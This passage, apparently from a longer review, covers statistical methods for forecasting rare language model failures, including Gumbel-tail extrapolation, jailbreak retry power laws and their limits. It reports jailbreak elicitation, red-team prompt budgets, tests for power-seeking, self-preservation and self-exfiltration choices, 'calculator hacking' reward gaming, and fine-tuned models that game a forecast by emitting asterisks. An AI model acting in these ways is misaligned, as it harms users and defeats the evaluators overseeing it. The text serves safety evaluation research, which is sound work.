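# Forecasting rare language model behaviours before deployment: methods, validity and limits

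## Why behaviours too rare for testing appear after release

Before releasing a large language model, developers and outside evaluators test it by sending it prompts and counting the replies that show something unwanted, such as instructions for making a poison or a false claim to have done some work. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), such tests usually use hundreds to thousands of prompts, whereas models in public use answer billions a day. Forecasting rare behaviours means using the test results to estimate how often a failure will occur in public use.

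### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose that a model fails once in a million uses, so that the probability of failure is *p* = 0.000001, and that the uses are independent of one another. The chance that *n* uses all pass without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ.

A failure with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each use has about a 63% chance (1 − 1/e) of appearing at least once in a million uses, and a 95% chance in three million. A tester who tried 1,000 prompts before release would have had a 99.9% chance of not seeing it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, the same failure would occur about 2,500 times a day.

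Failures can be far more common than that and still escape testing. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports rates of misbehaviour in OpenAI's real ChatGPT traffic. Calculator hacking, their name for one way of gaming the training objective, appeared in 35 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. A random sample of 1,000 replies would contain no examples of it about 70% of the time.

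Most of the figures in the table below come from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), which tabulated the chance of a clean result for tests of several sizes. The bottom row and the last column are additions calculated the same way.

| True failure rate | Clean result with 520 prompts | With 10,000 | With 100,000 | Failures a day in 2.5 billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
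| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 25 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | under 0.1% | 250,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 25,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 2,500 |

### What a clean test rules out

A test with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. At 95% confidence, the limit is the rate *p* at which all *n* tests would pass only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/*n* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Zero failures in 1,000 tests is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 1,000, which would produce 7.5 million failures a day at 2.5 billion uses a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

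Medicine has relied on the rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its use for side effects that did not appear in a trial. Kaur applies it to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, where a perfect score is consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. Kaur doesn't dismiss such tests, which can still detect more common failures. If a model fails on one prompt in 100, the chance that it passes all 299 prompts in a test is under 5%. Reaching the same assurance for a failure rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

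These ceilings also assume that prompts are independent. Test writers often produce families of prompts by rewording a template, and a model that handles one prompt in a family well will probably handle the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation within it. Kaur calculates that with families of 25 and a correlation of just 0.1, a test's effective size is 29% of its nominal size. A thousand such prompts then provide about as much information as 290 independent ones, and the ceiling rises from 3 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100.

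A separate difficulty is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used in testing and those met after release. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the test sets might still resemble what real attackers send. But without some argument connecting the test prompts to real ones, finding no failures in testing sets no upper limit on how often the model fails after release. Jones and colleagues treat distribution shift and the small size of tests as separate problems. Even if the test prompts came from the same population as the real ones, a small test would still miss behaviours that appear in a large deployment.

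### One prompt, many possible replies

So far we have treated a "use" as a single trial that passes or fails, but it has two steps. The user chooses a prompt and the model writes a reply, and chance affects both.

A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal one time and compliance the next. Jones and colleagues define the *elicitation probability* of a prompt as the probability that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour being studied. A prompt that has produced no harmful answer in a thousand attempts may still have a small elicitation probability above zero. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language account of the same work, gives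 the example of a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) that seems not to work after thousands of attempts but succeeds around the millionth.

The elicitation probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that show the behaviour. There are far too many such replies to calculate this sum exactly, so researchers estimate it by sampling. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that even GPT-2, a small, old model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token replies.

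A model can respond differently to the same harmful request from run to run. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models, 20 times each, and labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. Some of this variation arose because Larsen also changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. With the temperature held at 1.0, 12% to 24% of requests still received more than one label across five runs.

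Larsen's labels came from other language models acting as *judges*, programs that decide whether a response shows the behaviour. The two judges gave the same label 89% of the time. For one of the models tested, the share of requests with changing labels was 32% under the first judge and 27% under the second. Any measured rate in this field therefore depends on the judge. When a behaviour is very rare, the judge's false alarms can far outnumber the real cases. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 and the behaviour occurs once in a million replies, there will be about a hundred false alarms for every real case.

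### Rare prompts and rare responses

A deployment's failure rate is the average of the elicitation probabilities over the prompts that users send. Very different models can have the same average. One model might fail every time on one prompt in a million and never on the rest, while another might fail on any prompt once in a million responses. Each would produce 2,500 failures a day at ChatGPT's volume, and each would almost certainly pass a test of 1,000 prompts with one response per prompt.

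Sampling more responses to the same 1,000 prompts would distinguish the two models. Ten million responses to a single prompt would include about ten failures from the second model, while the first would produce none, however many responses were sampled, unless the test included the fatal prompt. Searching for strange prompts could expose the first model but would not help with the second, whose failures don't depend on how strange the prompt is. Real models presumably fall between the two, with a failure probability at or near zero on many prompts and much higher on a few.

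Researchers have mostly studied either unusual prompts or unusual responses, not both. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers only unusual prompts. It uses a setting introduced by Wu and Hilton, in which inputs are drawn at random and the model always picks its most likely next token. The goal is to estimate how often that token is a particular rare one, with probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion. Yang and colleagues fix the prompt and study unusual responses to it. Jones and colleagues cover both, using many prompts that each have their own elicitation probability.

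Published test results can blur the distinction between the share of prompts that draw a bad response and the share of responses that are bad. Kaur cites the documentation of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) drew a response worse than a reference refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the document doesn't give the number of bad ones. The share of bad responses matters to users, but nobody outside the company can work it out from the published figures.

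### The cost of simply counting

The obvious way to measure an elicitation probability is to draw many responses from the *target model*, the model whose behaviour is in question, have the judge examine each, and divide the failures by the total. This is *naive sampling*, also known as direct or brute-force Monte Carlo. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, work out its cost. With *N* independent samples, the estimate is right on average and has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. Taking the square root and dividing by *p* gives the typical error as a fraction of the true value, δ, which for small *p* is about

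δ ≈ 1/√(*Np*), so that *N* ≈ 1/(*p*δ²).

For an error of about 10%, δ is 0.1 and *N* is 100/*p*. The expected number of failures, *Np*, is then 100, and a count that averages 100 typically varies by about 10 in either direction. With only 1/*p* samples, the expected number of failures is one, which gives little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate of *p*. Liu and colleagues suggest a million samples for an event of probability one in 100,000, which would produce about ten failures and an error near 30%.

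For a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses, the 10% standard requires 100 million responses to one prompt. Generating that many is expensive, and a test with 1,000 prompts would cost 1,000 times as much. ChatGPT's users generate 100 million responses in about an hour, so use after release quickly overtakes the testing that came before it. Sampling can miss rare behaviours even in tiny models. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) drew 4.2 million continuations of one story opening from a model with eight million parameters, built to write for small children. They wanted to measure how often it would produce text that is very hard to read, but many of the intervals at the extreme end of the readability scale contained no samples.

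The great merit of naive sampling, as Beck and Zuev stress, is that its accuracy depends only on *N* and *p*, however complicated the failures are and however many forms they take. More sophisticated methods are faster but somewhat less robust, and researchers check them against naive sampling as far into the *tail* (the extreme end of a distribution) as is practical.

### Finding, estimating and extrapolating

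In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. One reproducible success proves that the model is capable of the behaviour, a possibility that no number of clean results can rule out. As Yang and colleagues note, a success does not show how common the behaviour is, because red teaming searches for the worst prompts instead of sampling prompts in proportion to their use.

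Estimating a rate requires defining the population first (a particular prompt or kind of prompt, with responses sampled in a particular way) and then measuring within it. When naive sampling takes too much compute, a better scheme can make failures appear more often and correct the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a pipeline of this sort, which takes a target model, a set of prompts and a judge and returns an estimated probability of harmful output for each prompt. The failures in the sample are real, and with enough samples the estimate from a sound scheme converges on the true rate.

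Extrapolation makes predictions about prompts that nobody has sampled. Jones and colleagues, for example, use 900 prompts to predict how risky the worst of 90,000 would be. Using more compute on the 900 gives more precise estimates of how likely each is to produce the behaviour, but it cannot show that the pattern among them holds in a sample a hundred times larger. That is an assumption about the shape of the tail, and for a real deployment the developer can check it only after release.

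### Where the methods come from

Most of the sampling methods are much older than language models. Beck and Zuev write that Monte Carlo simulation began in mathematical physics and that importance sampling followed soon after. Importance sampling draws samples from a second distribution in which the rare event is common, then reweights each sample to recover the original probability. Engineers use such methods to calculate the chance that a bridge fails in an earthquake or an aircraft in turbulence. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) discusses importance sampling alongside multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event through intermediate stages and multiplies their larger probabilities together. It also warns that importance sampling with a badly chosen second distribution can do much worse than naive sampling. Dorman and colleagues borrow from other techniques, which chemists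 and statistical physicists developed to simulate molecules.

Rare-event methods from engineering could not be applied to language models unchanged. An engineer can usually track a continuous quantity, such as the stress in a beam, that shows how close a simulated run came to disaster. With a language model, the outcome is often binary, such as whether an agent deleted important data, and Yang and colleagues explain that a method then needs some other signal to guide it. Researchers had applied splitting to image classifiers by 2019. Wu and Hilton's work on single tokens followed in 2024, and most of the methods for whole responses date from 2026.

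Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample and how they grow with sample size. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of only three families of curves, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues applied the theory to forecasting rare language model behaviours by treating the riskiest prompts in a test as the extremes of a sample.

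## Extrapolating from the riskiest test prompts to a larger deployment

The riskiest of 100,000 prompts is usually riskier than the riskiest of 1,000. Jones and colleagues, a group mostly from Anthropic, measure how fast the highest elicitation probabilities rise with the number of prompts in a small test, and assume that the same trend continues for larger numbers of prompts. They write *m* for the number of test prompts and *n* for the number of prompts after release, and assume that both sets come from the same source.

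The test doesn't need to contain any failures, because the elicitation probability of a prompt the model passed still measures how likely the model was to fail on that prompt.

### Three quantities to forecast

All the forecasts rest on one curve. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds:

P(elicitation probability ≥ *Q*(*n*)) = 1/*n*.

*Q*(100) is the level that the riskiest 1% of prompts reach. A test with 1,000 prompts gives a fair estimate of *Q*(100) and a rough one of *Q*(1,000), but *Q*(100,000) lies outside the data. Jones and colleagues use the curve to forecast three things.

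The *worst-query risk* is the largest elicitation probability among the *n* prompts, or roughly the success rate of the best jailbreak that many attackers will find. The forecast for it is *Q*(*n*), but the actual maximum varies by chance. Each prompt has a one-in-*n* chance of exceeding *Q*(*n*), so the chance that at least one of the *n* prompts does is about 63%. Even someone who knew the curve exactly would therefore underestimate the maximum more often than not.

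The *behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts that routinely produce the behaviour, meaning that their elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 0.5. To forecast it, one finds where the curve crosses the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, if *Q*(1,000,000) = 0.5, the behaviour frequency is one in a million.

The *aggregate risk* is the probability that at least one of the *n* prompts, each answered once, produces the behaviour. If the prompts have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it equals

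1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

This is the closest of the three to what happens in a deployment. Jones and colleagues forecast it by simulation. They draw *n* elicitation probabilities at random and put them into the formula. The probabilities for ordinary prompts come from the test, and those for prompts rarer than one in *m* come from the extrapolated curve.

### The Gumbel-tail method

Extending the curve directly would soon run into trouble, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

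ψ = −log(−log *p*),

with natural logarithms. The score has no ceiling. A probability of 0.0001 has a score of −2.2, a probability of 0.5 has a score of 0.4, and the score grows without limit as *p* approaches 1.

Now let *S*(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The central assumption is that among high scores the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*, with *a* negative.

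Each equal increase in score removes the same fraction of the remaining prompts. To find *a* and *b*, the tester takes the ten highest-scoring test prompts and divides each one's rank by about *m*, so the riskiest of 1,000 prompts counts as one in 1,000, the second riskiest as two in 1,000, and so on. The tester then plots each prompt's score against the logarithm of this fraction and fits a line to the ten points by ordinary least squares.

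By definition, a share 1/*n* of prompts score above the score that corresponds to *Q*(*n*). Calling that score ψₙ and putting it into the line gives

−log *n* = *a*ψₙ + *b*, and so ψₙ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

The paper prints the last step with log *n* − *b* in the brackets, which does not follow from the line before it. The version here agrees with the one that Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, use in their analysis of the method. Converting the score back into a probability gives

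−log *Q*(*n*) = e^(*b*/*a*) · *n*^(1/*a*).

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log *Q* by the same factor, which is less than 1 because *a* is negative.

### A worked example

Suppose that *Q*(100) is 0.0001 and *Q*(1,000) is 0.001. Then −log *Q* falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91, and the method assumes that it falls by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

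| Number of prompts, *n* | −log *Q*(*n*) | *Q*(*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5% |

The probability itself rose tenfold between the first two rows. Extending that trend would give forecasts of 10% at 100,000 prompts, 100% at a million and an impossible 1,000% at ten million.

In this example, *a* is about −8.0 and *b* is about −22.4. With these values, the formula printed in the paper gives a *Q*(1,000) of 97% instead of 0.1%. The published forecasts could not have come from that formula, so the error is presumably only in the text.

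The same line gives the other two quantities. It reaches a probability of 10% at about 6.6 million prompts, so the behaviour frequency for that threshold is one in 6.6 million. If the line also describes the less risky prompts, the average elicitation probability is about 8 in a million, and the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure, is 54% for 100,000 prompts answered once each. The riskiest of those prompts would typically fail only about one time in 50. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that aggregate risk could be high even when no single prompt was dangerous by itself.

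### Why the tail might be straight

Extreme value theory allows three kinds of tail: *Gumbel* tails, which thin out exponentially; heavy tails, which thin out more slowly; and bounded tails, which end at a fixed maximum. In the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above *x* is 1 − exp(−e^(−(*x*−μ)/β)), where μ and β set the distribution's position and width. For large *x*, this share is very nearly e^(−(*x*−μ)/β), whose logarithm is a straight line in *x*, and the method is named after this tail.

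The theory does not determine which kind of tail a given model's scores have. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with the scaling laws of language model training, in which the logarithm of a model's loss falls linearly with the logarithm of computing power. The loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, and picking the riskiest of *n* prompts is also a kind of optimisation, with *n* in the role of computing power. By analogy, −log(−log *p*) for the riskiest prompt might rise linearly with log *n*. They offer this as intuition, and the support for the method comes from how well its forecasts turned out.

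A forecast can be inaccurate even when the distribution belongs to the Gumbel family, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out. The normal distribution, or bell curve, belongs to this family, but the logarithm of its tail bends steadily downwards. The bend matters little over a short distance far out in the tail, but the method has to extend a straight line a long way from wherever the test ends.

Jones and colleagues also use the bell curve in the baseline against which they test their method. This *log-normal baseline* calculates the mean and standard deviation of all *m* scores, assumes the scores are normally distributed and works out the expected maximum of *n* draws from that distribution. It is called log-normal because −log *p* is log-normally distributed under this assumption. The comparison is between a straight line through the top ten scores and a curved tail inferred from all of them.

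### Forecasting misuse

For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. The researchers removed prompts that already contained the key word of the answer. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models Anthropic had made them from.

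Measuring so many elicitation probabilities by sampling would have taken too much compute, so most of the experiments use a proxy. For each question, the researchers wrote one sentence containing the answer and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence. This probability, however small, can be computed from the model's token probabilities in a single pass. A second proxy is the probability of one key word given the part of the sentence before it, which corresponds to an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's reply.

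To test the forecasts of worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues divided each collection of prompts into a test set of 100 to 1,000 and a deployment set of 10,000 to 90,000. They report the *log error*, the difference between forecast and truth in powers of ten, so a log error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The average was 1.7 for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.4 for the log-normal baseline. The Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 prompts cut the Gumbel-tail method's average log error by 0.68 and the baseline's by only 0.08. In the case they highlight, forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

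An average log error of 1.7 is still a factor of 50, and the errors were very uneven. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one power of ten, the other 28% must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average, a factor of over 1,000. Many of these larger errors probably involve tiny probabilities, since a model rarely has much chance of writing one exact sentence. The average absolute error was below 0.02. A forecast of one in a trillion when the true probability is one in a billion has a log error of 3, but few developers would act differently on the two.

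The gap between the methods was far wider for behaviour frequency. The researchers used the key-word probabilities, set thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, and made forecasts only where no test prompt had crossed the threshold. As the number of test prompts increased from 100 to 1,000, the Gumbel-tail method's log error fell from 0.84 to 0.76, while the baseline's rose from 3.3 to 4.0. Extra prompts mostly add information about the middle of the distribution, and a better fit there made the baseline's forecasts of the extreme worse.

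For aggregate risk, the researchers simulated deployments of up to 500,000 prompts. They had only 100,000 prompts per question, so the larger deployments reuse prompts, which they say slightly understates the true risk.

The table gives the average log errors Jones and colleagues report for these experiments and for their tests on misaligned choices (described below). The brackets show each error as a factor.

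| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 (50) | 2.4 (250) |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 0.8 (6) | 3.7 (4,500) |
| Misuse: aggregate risk, 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 (20) | 2.5 (330) |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 (1.1) | 0.12 (1.3) |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 (11) | 4.1 (12,500) |

A smaller experiment comes closer to measuring harm. The researchers sampled 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 responses for some substances, and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. They kept only substances for which early prompts had elicitation probabilities below 0.5. The log error for worst-query risk was 0.17, a factor of 1.5. Using the highest probability in the test as the forecast, without extrapolating, gave a log error of 0.47, a factor of 3. In some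 cases, every test prompt was below 0.5 but at least one deployment prompt was above it. The method predicted this 75% of the time, while the highest test value could not predict it because it was itself below 0.5.

These are the best results in the misuse experiments, but they cover an easier range. With 100 responses per prompt, the lowest measurable rate above zero is 1%. The deployment sets were also smaller, at 1,000 to 10,000 prompts. The plotted top quantiles followed the expected line for many of the substances, but not all.

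### Misaligned choices and red-teaming budgets

In the second set of experiments, which involved no attackers, Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts. These are standing instructions that developers usually give a language model they build on, for example to act as a medical assistant. The prompts covered 21 fields of work and 15 tones of voice, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked 107 multiple-choice questions under them. Each question offered two actions, one of which counted as power-seeking, self-preservation or self-exfiltration (copying itself or important information elsewhere). The elicitation probability of a system prompt was the probability that the model chose that action.

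The worst-query forecasts had an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Their advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the test had pushed the model past 50%, which is when a developer would most want a forecast. In those cases, the errors were 0.14 for the worst-query forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions at a time, by averaging or other methods, neither forecast was clearly better.

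The very small log errors for worst-query risk in the table are weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than they seem. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so when the true maximum is 0.6, an overestimate can have a log error of at most 0.22. The questions are also a loose test of misalignment. In one, a government agency asks for help, and the model counts as power-seeking if it would rather draft new policies than analyse data on existing ones.

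The researchers also tested whether the forecasts could help a red team with a fixed budget choose which model should write its attack prompts. The options were Claude 3.5 Haiku and the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they assumed to cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. They fitted a line to a few hundred prompts from each model to forecast which would produce the single most effective prompt within the budget. The forecasts picked the right model in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' best prompts differed in effectiveness by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. In one example, Sonnet's prompts were better and the best of them improved faster as more were written, but the forecast correctly favoured ten times as many prompts from Haiku.

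### What the stand-ins leave out

The probability that a model produces one exact sentence differs from the probability of harm, because the model can give the same dangerous answer in many other wordings. Two prompts that are equally likely to elicit the answer may also differ greatly in how likely they are to elicit that sentence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* raises this objection and instead uses a judge's verdict on whole responses, with a method that takes less compute to measure each prompt's elicitation probability.

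It also includes its own forecasting test. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways that kept its meaning and were not designed as attacks. Rewording alone could change the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. With Llama-3.1-8B, one request had a probability of about one in eight million, while its worst rewording had a probability of 28%. The researchers then used a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict how likely the worst of the remaining prompts was to exceed various levels of risk, and the predictions closely matched the results.

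This is evidence that such forecasts can work when the target is any output judged harmful, rather than one fixed sentence. It is a weak test of extrapolation, because the deployment set was only about twice the size of the test set. The random split also put rewordings of nearly every request in both sets, so the "unseen" prompts were mostly new versions of requests already in the test set.

The prompts in the original experiments were artificial too. In the main misuse experiments, one model generated all 100,000 prompts for each substance from a single set of instructions. Real users come from many groups with different aims, and they change their behaviour in response to the model, which Jones and colleagues leave for later work.

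### How much ten points can show

Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among future improvements. Schwarzer and Niekum have since worked out how large the uncertainty is, even when the tail is perfectly straight and the test prompts are representative.

Part of the forecast error is a bias towards overestimating risk. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts as a one-in-1,000 prompt, but by luck it may be a one-in-300 or a one-in-5,000 prompt. On a logarithmic scale, its true rarity is on average greater than the method assumes. The fitted line therefore tends to be too steep, and the fitting procedure adds to this. When the method fits ten points and extrapolates a hundredfold, the average forecast is what one would expect for a deployment 4.6 times as large as the real one. The results from Jones and colleagues are consistent with this bias. Their misuse forecasts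 were too low only 34% of the time, whereas forecasts made with perfect knowledge of the curve would have been too low 63% of the time. In the red-teaming experiment, the overestimates grew with the length of the extrapolation.

Changing the rarity assigned to each point can remove most of the bias, but the larger part of the error is due to chance. For an extrapolation from 44 prompts to 891, bias accounts for only about a tenth of the mean squared error, and Schwarzer and Niekum show that no forecast of this general kind from the same ten scores could reduce the total mean squared error by much more than half. If the worked example above were extended from 1,000 prompts to 20,000 and the riskiest prompt really had an elicitation probability of 0.9%, a chance error of typical size would produce a forecast of about 4% if too high or 0.08% if too low.

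Real tails may also bend, which is hard to detect with a small test. Statisticians describe the bend with a shape parameter, which is zero for a Gumbel tail, positive for a heavy one and negative for a bounded one. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tried to measure it for the toxicity of replies from four open models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, with the top 100 treated as the tail, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the shape parameter from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. The pilot data had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 prompts in the tail alone.

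By the formula behind that calculation, a shape estimated from ten points has a standard error of roughly 0.3. In the worked example, a shape of −0.3 (a bounded tail) would lower the true figure for 100,000 prompts from 2% to 0.6%, and a shape of +0.3 (a heavy tail) would raise it to 14%. For a billion prompts, the figure would be 1% with the bounded tail, 29% with the straight tail and practically 100% with the heavy tail.

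Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations of at most about three orders of magnitude, since checking more would have required millions of prompts. They suggest that extending the forecast to billions of prompts takes only slightly more extrapolation on the logarithmic plot. The extra distance is small on that plot, but from a test of 1,000 prompts it doubles the extrapolation from three orders of magnitude to six. A bend too slight to notice over the first three can substantially change the forecast at that distance.

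Zhou's results give the Gumbel assumption some support. Zhou converted the toxicity scores from a 0-to-1 scale to log-odds, which have no upper limit, and found shape parameters between −0.18 and 0 in all four models. These values indicate tails that are close to Gumbel or slightly bounded. The same data had looked heavy-tailed on the original scale. But these were toxicity scores for single replies, and elicitation probabilities may behave differently.

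### Kinds of prompt that the test lacks

A straight line through the test scores is no help if the worst prompts in deployment are of a kind missing from the test. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual and very effective trick. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 will include about ten. The test scores then cover only ordinary prompts, and the forecast may be far too low even if the test prompts were drawn from the right population.

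Schwarzer and Niekum looked for such failures in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They took 85,601 prompts from conversations marked as toxic and defined the elicitation probability as the chance that a model's reply would begin with a word on a list of offensive terms. They tested eleven open models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. The typical forecast was too low by a factor of between 5 and 246, depending on the model, at the deployment size where that model's forecasts were least accurate. Larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones.

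These tests were hard on the method because they used only 44 prompts, less than half the size of the smallest test set in the original experiments, and because choosing the worst deployment size for each model makes the factors larger. In a separate analysis of WildChat, with 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 in deployment, the average forecast was too high for four of five measures, which ranged from the length of a reply to its toxicity. For offensive first words from the smallest Qwen3 model, forecasts for a deployment ten times larger than the test were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that scores like these approach a ceiling, so the real tail flattens while the forecast line keeps rising. Since forecasts can be too low or too high, a developer cannot assume that they err on the side of caution.

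### A law about prompts or about the model

The power law may reflect how harmfulness varies across a set of prompts more than it reflects the model. If a prompt writer produces many weak attacks and a few strong ones, the top elicitation probabilities will rise steeply with the number of prompts, whatever the target model. The red-teaming experiment supports this, since the risk to the same target rose faster with prompts from Sonnet than with prompts from Haiku. The slope therefore depends on both the model and the prompt source, and a developer who measures it on one source has no reason to expect the same slope on another. This doesn't invalidate the forecasts in the experiments, where the test and deployment prompts came from the same source, but it means that a forecast cannot serve as a general safety rating for the model.

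The tail also depends on the model, even when the prompts and the score are held fixed. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose an unusual remedy. They fine-tune the model itself until its riskiest prompts fall on the line. In a game where prompts try to extract a secret password from a small model, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords not used in training. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the error about threefold on the toxic WildChat prompts.

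A model trained on the forecast can improve its score without becoming safer or more useful. In the first attempts on WildChat, the forecasts improved greatly, but the models the researchers checked no longer gave usable answers to ordinary questions. Most of their replies were strings of asterisks, which contain no offensive words.

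## Extrapolating from a few attempts per prompt to many

A user who doesn't get the answer they want can ask again, and an attacker can automate the retries. Forecasting the effect of retries means keeping the prompts fixed and increasing the number of attempts at each, whereas extrapolating from the riskiest test prompts forecasts what happens as the number of prompts grows. For example, a tester might try each of 159 harmful requests 100 times and forecast how many would succeed at least once in 1,000 tries each.

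### Success within *k* attempts

If a prompt has elicitation probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts produces the behaviour is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Averaging this over the *m* prompts in a set gives

pass@*k* = (1/*m*) × the sum over prompts of [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ].

The name pass@*k* comes from tests of programming and mathematics, where success means a correct answer. Jailbreak researchers call the same quantity the attack success rate at *N*, or ASR@*N*. They often vary the wording at random on each attempt, and *p* is then an average over wordings as well as responses. A prompt is *broken* once an attempt has produced the behaviour. The *unbroken share* after *k* attempts is 1 − pass@*k*, which is the average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ across prompts.

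With *n* attempts per prompt, a tester can estimate pass@*k* directly for any *k* up to *n* by calculating how often a random selection of *k* of those attempts would include a success. This is impossible for larger *k* because there are too few attempts to select from. Putting each prompt's observed success rate into the formula gives an estimate for any *k*, but it treats a prompt with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. If that prompt's true elicitation probability were one in 200, it would have a 99% chance of breaking within 1,000 attempts.

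### Why the average follows a power law

For a single prompt, retries work quickly. With an elicitation probability of 1%, the chance of remaining unbroken is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Whole sets of prompts break much more slowly. In 2024, Brown and colleagues, studying mathematics problems, and Hughes and colleagues, studying jailbreaks, both found that the average followed a power law:

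−log(pass@*k*) ≈ *a* · *k*^(−*b*).

Once most prompts are broken, −log(pass@*k*) nearly equals the unbroken share, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts that share by about the same factor. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) lists fitted values of *b* between 0.26 and 0.49 for text jailbreaks of six commercial models. With those values, making ten times as many attempts reduces the unbroken share to between 32% and 55% of its previous level.

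Schaeffer and colleagues trace the power law to differences between prompts. *k* attempts break nearly all prompts with *p* well above 1/*k* and almost none with *p* well below it, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of prompts with *p* below 1/*k*. If the share of prompts with *p* below *x* is proportional to *x*ᵇ, the unbroken share is proportional to *k*^(−*b*).

They also prove a precise version. If the density of prompts near *p* = 0 behaves like *C* · *p*^(*b*−1), then for large *k*

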